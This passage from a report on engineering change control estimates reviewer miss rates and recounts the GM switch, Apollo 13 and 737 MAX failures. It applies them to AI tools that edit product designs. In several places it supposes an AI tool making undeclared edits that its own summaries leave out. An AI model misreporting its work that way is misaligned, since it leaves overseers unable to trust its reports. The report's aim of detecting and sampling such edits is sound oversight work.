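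THERP accounts for this with five levels of dependence. If N is the second reviewer's usual miss rate, her miss rate for errors that the first reviewer has already missed is:

N + d(1 − N)

Here d ranges from 0, for independent reviewers, to 1, for reviewers who always miss the same errors. For high dependence, d is 0.5, so the second reviewer misses 55 percent (0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) of the errors the first one missed. Both reviewers therefore miss the same 5.5 percent (0.1 × 0.55) of all errors.

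| Dependence | d | Second reviewer misses, of what the first missed | Both miss, of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 10% | 1.0% |
| Low | 0.05 | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 23% | 2.3% |
| High | 0.5 | 55% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% |

With high dependence, the second reviewer cuts missed errors by a little less than half, whereas an independent reviewer would cut them by 90 percent.

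The values of d are less reliable than their precision suggests. Yang and Park, in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that the original values had no supporting evidence, and use experimental data to revise them. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has since developed a model of how a first failure changes the circumstances of later actions. In a PLM system, for example, a first reviewer who misses the fillets approves the change order. The second reviewer sees that approval and may check less carefully than she would have alone.

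In *Check Mate*, Watson and Sides (2018) reviewed human checking in hazardous industries and found little evidence to justify companies' confidence in two-person checks. Hospital staff often double-check medicines, but studies were insufficient to show whether this reduces errors. At a UK nuclear site, checks had become habitual, and staff assumed that someone else would spot any mistake. Some also hesitated to question a more senior colleague's work. Watson and Sides add that two people sometimes perform worse than one.

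For an independent check, they recommend that the second person work at a different time, in a different place, and from different sources of information. The last condition matters most for AI edits, because two engineers in different countries can review a change a week apart and still depend on the same AI summary.

A medical accident in Kelly and Boring's course shows how two checkers can miss an error when they rely on the same source. In November 1991, a physicist preparing a cancer patient's radiation treatment picked up another patient's chart and entered its data into the machine, which printed the treatment settings. When he and a doctor checked the printout against the chart, it matched because its data came from that chart.

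The treatment had already begun when an observer asked how long it would last. The doctor expected about 90 seconds, while the physicist said more than 400. This disagreement led the doctor to recheck the chart, and he found that it belonged to someone else. The patient's lips had received an unintended dose of radiation, though he had shown no ill effects by the time investigators visited. The formal comparison had missed the error because both documents had the same origin, but the doctor's time estimate did not come from the chart, so it could reveal the mistake.

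Suppose two engineers review the AI tool's edits by reading only its summaries, which mention nine out of ten bad edits. Each engineer catches every bad edit that a summary mentions, so both miss the same 10 percent and their errors are completely dependent. Adding more reviewers who read only the same summaries would not help.

Reviewers who read only the summary will miss every undeclared edit. The second reviewer should work from the old and new models instead. She might still miss the fillets, but the summary would not be the cause.

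### How many bad edits reach release

The number of bad edits that a company releases is the number of edits, multiplied by the share that are bad, multiplied by the share of bad edits that every checker misses. All the rates below are assumptions for illustration. Suppose again that 30 of the 1,000 edits an AI tool makes each year include an undeclared change.

| Check before release | Bad edits missed | Bad edits released per year |
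|---|---|---|
| Two reviewers who read only the AI's summary | 100% | 30 |
| One reviewer who examines the model | 10% | 3 |
| Two reviewers who examine the model, with high dependence | 5.5% | 1.65 |
| Two independent reviewers who examine the model | 1% | 0.3 |
| Software comparison that misses 5%, then two reviewers with high dependence | 0.275% | 0.08 |

What reviewers look at matters more than how many there are. Replacing two people who read the summary with one who examines the model prevents 27 releases a year, while adding a second, highly dependent reviewer prevents only one or two more.

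The last row is probably too optimistic. It assumes that reviewers are as likely to notice an edit the software missed as any other edit. But software tends to miss the smallest geometric changes, which are also the hardest for people to see.

If one in ten undeclared edits weakens the part, a single reviewer who examines the model would let through an average of 0.3 dangerous edits a year. The chance of releasing at least one in any year would be about one in four, and a single release can affect every unit the factory builds from that design.

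A more accurate tool can still lead to more bad releases if it increases the number of changes to review. Suppose engineers make 200 design changes a year, 1 percent of them are bad, and an unhurried reviewer misses 1 percent of the bad ones. The company releases 0.02 bad changes a year, or one every 50 years. It then buys an AI tool that makes half as many errors per change but raises the number of changes to 2,000 a year, of which 10 are bad. If the reviewer now has barely enough time and misses 10 percent of the bad changes, as the SPAR-H factor implies, the company releases one bad change a year, 50 times as many as before.

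A company can replace these assumptions with its own measurements by planting known errors in practice changes that it never releases. If a reviewer missed 5 of 50 planted errors, her estimated miss rate would be 10 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 3 to 22 percent. The company should have two reviewers check the same 50 changes and record their results separately. If each missed five errors, and three of these were the same, the pair would have missed 6 percent, compared with the 1 percent expected from independent reviewers. The second signature would then be adding much less protection than it seemed to.

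## Accidents, recalls and records of past changes

Accident investigations complement trials that test reviewers with planted errors, because they show how real design changes got past review, often years before anyone noticed. People made and approved every change in the General Motors ignition switch, Apollo 13 and Boeing 737 MAX cases without AI. The controls that failed in these cases are much the same as those companies now rely on to catch bad edits by AI tools.

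### A new ignition switch with an old part number

In the mid-2000s, General Motors (GM) sold the Chevrolet Cobalt and other small cars with an ignition switch that turned too easily. A knock or a heavy key ring could move the key from "run" to "accessory" while the car was moving, which cut engine power and could stop the airbags from inflating. According to a timeline in the hearing records of the U.S. House of Representatives (2014), GM opened an investigation into stalling Cobalts on 23 June 2005 and closed it five days later. The remedy was a service bulletin that recommended lighter key rings and an insert for the key.

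In late 2005, the GM engineer responsible for the switch, Ray DeGiorgio, discussed a stronger spring and plunger with the supplier, Delphi. The plunger is the spring-loaded pin that holds the key in position. According to Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect*, Delphi produced a switch with a new plunger and a new circuit board to address a separate problem with starting the car. DeGiorgio approved the switch in April 2006, and production began some time after 26 June. The new switch kept the old part number.

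The change made the switch safer. McSwain Engineering (2014), an outside firm, measured the torque needed to turn the key from "run" to "accessory". It was 9.24 newton-centimetres in a switch from 2005 and nearly twice that, 17.57, in a new replacement part.

A new part number should have made this difference visible. Under the form, fit and function test, the two switches were not interchangeable, because they fitted the same car but did not perform equally well. Automotive News Europe's *Blame for switch from hell falls heavily on one GM engineer* (2014) reports that keeping the number also broke GM's own rules. The control depended on one engineer applying a rule to his own change, and nobody corrected him when he didn't. Anton Valukas, a former US attorney who led GM's internal inquiry, found that DeGiorgio could not explain why he had kept the number.

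The old part number misled GM's investigators. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) reports that someone at GM noticed that the airbag failures stopped after the 2007 model year and wondered whether the switch had changed. In 2009, and again later under oath, DeGiorgio denied changing it, and he told the inquiry that he did not remember approving the change. GM assigned an investigator to the airbag failures in August 2011. Delphi confirmed the new spring and plunger on 29 October 2013, seven and a half years after their validation.

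Even then, GM could not tell exactly which cars had which switch. A GM slide published by the U.S. House of Representatives lists the changeover point as unknown, so the change had no recorded effectivity. GM also did not know whether anyone had replaced switches outside warranty. Since both versions had the same part number, a mechanic repairing a newer car could have fitted an old, weak switch without realising it.

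Of the four failures, this one is the closest to an undeclared edit. The responsible engineer had approved the new switch, and an exhibit list from the U.S. House of Representatives includes a GM validation form for it dated 25 April 2006. But the parts list showed the same part number before and after the change. Measuring an old switch and a new one revealed the difference, much as comparing two CAD models would. An AI tool that drafts change orders could repeat the mistake by giving a part a new revision when it needs a new number.

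### Apollo 13 and the switches that stayed the same

In April 1970, an oxygen tank in Apollo 13's service module failed on the way to the Moon, and the crew only narrowly got home. The tank contained two electric heaters to maintain its pressure, each with a thermostatic switch that was meant to cut the power at about 27°C. Beech Aircraft built the tank for North American Rockwell, the main contractor, and bought the switches from a company called Metals and Controls. NASA's *Apollo Spacecraft Program Management Systems* sets out how the mismatch arose:

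| Date | Step | Heater supply |
|---|---|---|
| November 1962 | The main contractor's specification for the tank | 28 volts |
| 1963 | Beech's specification for the switches | 28 volts |
| February 1965 | The main contractor's revised specification for the tank | 65 volts added for use on the ground |
| July 1965 | Beech's revised specification for the switches | No change to suit 65 volts |
| March 1966 | Design review that set the baseline | Mismatch still in the design |

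The higher voltage let the ground crew pressurise the tank faster. The switches were rated for only 30 volts, according to NASA's *Findings, Determinations, and Recommendations*. They could carry current at 65 volts while they were cool and closed, but if one started to open, an arc could weld it shut.

About two weeks before launch, Apollo 13's oxygen tank would not empty in the usual way after a practice countdown, so engineers decided to boil off the oxygen by running the tank's heaters from a 65-volt supply. NASA's *Review and Analysis of Apollo 13 Accident* puts the total heating time at about eight hours. The heaters' switches should have opened as the tank warmed, but they failed, and parts of the heater assembly may have reached 540°C. The heat badly damaged the insulation on nearby wires. Nearly 56 hours into the flight, a short circuit set fire to the insulation inside the tank.

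When the main contractor added the 65-volt supply, someone should have traced the change from the supply through the heater to the switch as part of the impact assessment. Beech had an ideal opportunity to make the follow-on change to the switch's rating five months later, when it revised the switch specification, but it left the rating alone, and the main contractor never checked.

Stricter procedures afterwards did not help. NASA's *Report of Project Management Panel* called the spacecraft's configuration control "strict and rigorous" and found that staff were following it closely. But the mismatch predated the baseline, so the controls preserved a design that already contained the fault. The last acceptance review before delivery also covered only documented changes since an earlier review, which used reviewers' time efficiently but gave them nothing to review if a change had never been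 made.

Tests missed the fault because they did not reproduce the dangerous conditions. Beech opened and closed the switches in an oven but did not make them interrupt the heater current. In ordinary use, the heaters ran only in a fairly full tank, where the cold oxygen kept the switches closed.

The people who decided to fly the tank also had incomplete information. Neither the director of launch operations nor the spacecraft programme manager knew that the heaters had run for eight hours. The discussion centred on a loose filling tube. Beech showed that a short circuit there would release only 7 millijoules, which seemed harmless, but this was the wrong hazard to analyse. A history of the tank was on file, but nobody used it for the decision. A meter on the heater panel would have shown that the switches had not opened, but nobody checked it.

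A digital thread linking the supply voltage to the switch rating might have prevented the accident, but only if someone had entered that link in 1965. A person who thought of the link might have ordered the right switch anyway.

### The 737 MAX and an outdated safety analysis

Boeing gave the 737 MAX an automatic function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the limit on how far it could move the stabiliser. The figures usually given for this limit are 0.6 degrees before the change and 2.5 degrees after.

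Boeing should then have repeated its safety assessments, but Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* reports that it did not do so for the updated logic. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings caused MCAS to push the noses of two airliners down repeatedly, and both crashed. The crashes killed 346 people, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020).

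The earlier assessments depended heavily on how fast pilots would react. Under the certification rules, some failures count as catastrophic if pilots need at least 10 seconds to counter them, and the design must then include specific safeguards. Boeing concluded that pilots could respond to an MCAS malfunction in four seconds or less, which helped classify it as the less severe "major". But the House Transportation Committee describes a 10-second "catastrophic" test scenario involving a Boeing test pilot. That result should have made Boeing doubt its four-second assumption, especially once MCAS could move the stabiliser further.

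The FAA was a second possible safeguard, but Boeing did not tell it about the early simulator trials, even as the company refined and expanded MCAS. The committee blamed poor technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and insufficient oversight by the FAA. Better disclosure would have given the FAA a chance to object, but it might not have been enough, since the committee also found, according to Axios, that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request.

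The expansion of MCAS was mainly a harmful approved change. Boeing knowingly expanded the system and approved the change, but the analysis behind the approval was out of date. For the FAA, it was also partly an undeclared change, because the agency lacked information about it. The MAX had not yet entered service, so Boeing was changing a design in development, but a change to a released design can make a safety analysis obsolete in the same way.

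A comparison of the old and new software would easily have shown one limit rising from 0.6 to 2.5, but not what pilots would do when a sensor failed. A company that uses AI to edit software like this therefore needs a rule that certain differences automatically reopen the safety analysis, even if the edit changes only one number.

### The missing sabotage case

None of the three investigations found that anyone had tried to cause harm by altering product data, and official reports of such sabotage are hard to find. NASA's panel examined security at the sites that had held the Apollo 13 tank and found it satisfactory, but it reviewed the physical protection of the hardware, which would not have revealed an altered drawing.

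The lack of cases is weak evidence that sabotage is rare, because a flaw added deliberately may look like an ordinary defect, as the planted void did to the students. For now, the evidence that design files need protection against deliberate changes comes from known software flaws and researchers' demonstrations, with little from accident reports.

### What recalls show about changes after release

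Recalls cover far more failures than the few accidents that receive a long investigation. FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) reports an analysis of 3,140 device recalls between 1992 and 1998. The analysis attributed 242 of them (7.7 percent) to software failures. Of these, 192 (79 percent) came from defects that companies introduced when they changed the software after its first production and distribution.

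These numbers justify checking software changes carefully. They don't show that a change is riskier than the original software, because a device may go through dozens of changes during its life. Calculating the risk per change requires knowing how many changes the companies made. If they made 20,000 software changes in those years, about one in 100 led to a recall, compared with about one in 1,000 if they made 200,000.

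The analysis is also a poor guide to changes in mechanical parts. The 192 recalls were only about 6 percent of the total, and the guidance does not distinguish original faults from later changes among the 2,898 recalls with other causes. Some of those recalls may well have involved a redesigned bracket or a new material.

The data are also almost 30 years old. Devices now contain much more software, and manufacturers can update many of them over a network, so software probably accounts for a larger share of recalls today. The share caused by later changes is harder to guess, because frequent updates create more opportunities for mistakes, but automatic tests can catch some of them before release.

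### How often one change triggers another

*Change propagation analysis in complex technical systems* (Giffin, de Weck and colleagues, 2009) examines how often one change requires another, as in the case of the Apollo switches. It uses about 41,500 change requests from the eight-year development of a large sensor system, covering 46 areas of hardware, software and documents. An earlier study, *Change propagation in large technical systems* (Giffin, 2007), notes that most, but not all, of the requests were technical.

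The records linked each request to any "parent" that had triggered it and any "children" that it triggered. Pasqual (2010), in *Multilayer Network Modeling of Change Propagation for Engineering Change Management*, used these links to trace chains of changes. Of the 36,184 requests without a parent, 33,152 (nearly 92 percent) had no recorded children either. Only five chains reached a fifth generation, and none went further.

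Engineers at Westland Helicopters, by contrast, had told researchers in interviews that a change rarely happened alone, though they agreed that it usually spread no more than four steps. The company's chief engineers estimated that up to half of all changes were unexpected. The helicopter may have been more tightly connected than the sensor system, where about 80 percent of changes were small. People may also remember the changes that caused trouble better than the many that did not.

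The low rate of follow-on changes is reassuring, but a company can't tell in advance which few changes will spread. Some areas of the system were much more likely to spread changes than others. Researchers measure this with a change propagation index:

CPI = (changes out − changes in) / (changes out + changes in)

"Changes out" are changes an area triggers elsewhere, and "changes in" are changes other areas trigger in it. An area with eight changes out and one change in has an index of 7/9, or 0.78, which makes it a multiplier. An area that only receives changes has an index of −1 and is an absorber. Giffin and colleagues recommend managing multipliers more closely, and the same rule would be a sensible way to decide where an AI agent needs extra supervision.

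Pasqual applied the same index to individual engineers. It was positive for 75 percent of those who worked mainly on multiplier areas and negative for 67 percent of those who worked mainly on absorber areas. A company that wants to know whether its AI agent causes more follow-on work than its engineers should therefore compare them on the same parts of the product. Otherwise the agent could look careful just because it got easier assignments.

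Of the links that led to an accepted change, 78 percent had the follow-on change in the same area as the first change or in a directly connected one, while 22 percent had it in an area with no direct connection. A lead engineer on the project explained that colleagues in a hurry sometimes bypassed the intended structure, for example by adding a setting to a shared file that their part of the system was not supposed to use.

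An automatic impact check that looked only at directly connected areas would have missed about a fifth of these follow-on changes, even with a perfect map of the official connections. The figure may be lower for mechanical parts, since the system was largely software. But a heavier bracket can still affect a distant part by changing the balance or vibration of the whole machine.

Pasqual cites a 2006 survey by the Aberdeen Group, a business research firm, in which fewer than two thirds of engineering companies could identify the items that a change affected. Only 11 percent could produce a precise list that accounted for the connections between items. At a British engine maker, engineers said that most unexpected follow-on changes came from "stupid mistakes" over small details. Large changes caused fewer surprises there because people studied them more carefully. AI tools that produce many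 small edits could therefore cause most of their problems through changes that seem least worth studying.

### How much work reviewers have

The sensor project generated 41,551 requests in eight years, or about 100 a week. The records list 501 engineers and administrators, so the average was about one request per person every five weeks. The load was higher for many of them, because several people could handle the same request.

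Reviewers also got more than 100 changes in some weeks and fewer in others. Giffin and colleagues found that activity peaked late in the project, when integration and functional tests revealed problems that required rework. An engineer at that stage has more changes to assess and less time before the deadline. The late peak is also a sign that earlier design work and reviews had missed problems that the tests then found.

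Good figures for the time spent reviewing one change are scarce. The sensor project's records include a rating of expected effort from 0 to 5, but it combines evaluating a change with carrying it out. The records also show the months in which each request was created and last updated, but a request that stayed open for three months might have received three days of careful study or only a few hours on the last day. The US Air Force's target of 90 days to approve a formal proposal has the same limitation, since it covers elapsed time rather than time spent working on the proposal. Pasqual also cites research in which overstretched engineers had up to a month's work waiting.

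Reviewing 100 requests a week at an hour each would take two and a half full-time reviewers. If AI tools increased the number of requests tenfold, the same reviewers would have six minutes for each.

Some of the extra requests would be easy to reject. In the sensor project, 48.2 percent of the proposed changes went ahead. The rejection rate does not measure how many dangerous changes the reviewers stopped, because a company may reject a safe change for being too expensive or too late. Reviewers also spend time reading proposals they reject, so an AI tool that produced many poor ideas could weaken the review of its good ones.

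### Which failures never reach the records

Accident reports can't show how often change control fails, because they leave out the changes that went well. They also leave out bad changes that reviewers caught, so a company that studied only its accidents might conclude that its reviewers miss everything. The reports omit bad changes that have not yet hurt anyone as well, so a company that judged its reviewers only by the number of accidents might conclude that they miss almost nothing.

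Apollo shows how long a design fault can stay out of the records. Oxygen tanks essentially identical to the one that failed on Apollo 13 had worked on Apollo 7 to 12 and on several unmanned flights. No switch had ever needed to open at 65 volts before, so a list of faulty changes compiled in 1969 would not have included the mismatch between the switch and its power supply.

NASA's investigators tried to deal with this by comparing the failed tank's history with those of earlier tanks. Comparing histories is a good way to find what triggered an accident, and here it pointed to the unusual eight hours of heating. It is less useful for finding a fault that all the tanks share, since the ones that flew safely have it too. The investigators also had to test the switches at 65 volts to discover that the switches could not open properly.

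GM's records may also be missing changes to other parts. In WardsAuto's *GM Pledges to Fix Safety 'Failures,' But Questions Remain*, Mark Reuss, a senior GM executive, says that the Valukas report did not address other part-number changes. GM was unsure whether the same mistake had happened elsewhere. The switch change came to light because people had died and investigators kept asking why the failures stopped after one model year. A similarly hidden change to a door handle might never have prompted an investigation.

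The sensor project's records have a similar gap. They contain a follow-on change only if somebody noticed it was needed and filed a request. If an engineer changed one area and nobody noticed that another needed to change too, the first request would look like one of the 92 percent that triggered nothing. The share of changes that should have triggered another is therefore probably higher than the recorded share.

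Because of these gaps, past records probably understate undeclared edits and unauthorised changes, the two of the four failures that are most worrying in AI tools. A harmful approved change leaves a complete file, so investigators can find it once the part breaks. Undeclared edits and unauthorised changes are harder to trace because the description is missing or wrong, and investigators may blame the material or the user instead.

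A company could better estimate how often its changes include undeclared edits by drawing a random sample of past changes, including those that caused no complaints, and comparing the old and new design files for each. If it checked 300 changes and found undeclared edits in six, the estimated rate would be 2 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 4.3 percent. By sampling changes made by engineers and by AI tools separately, the company could also find out which group had more undeclared edits, without waiting for a part to fail.
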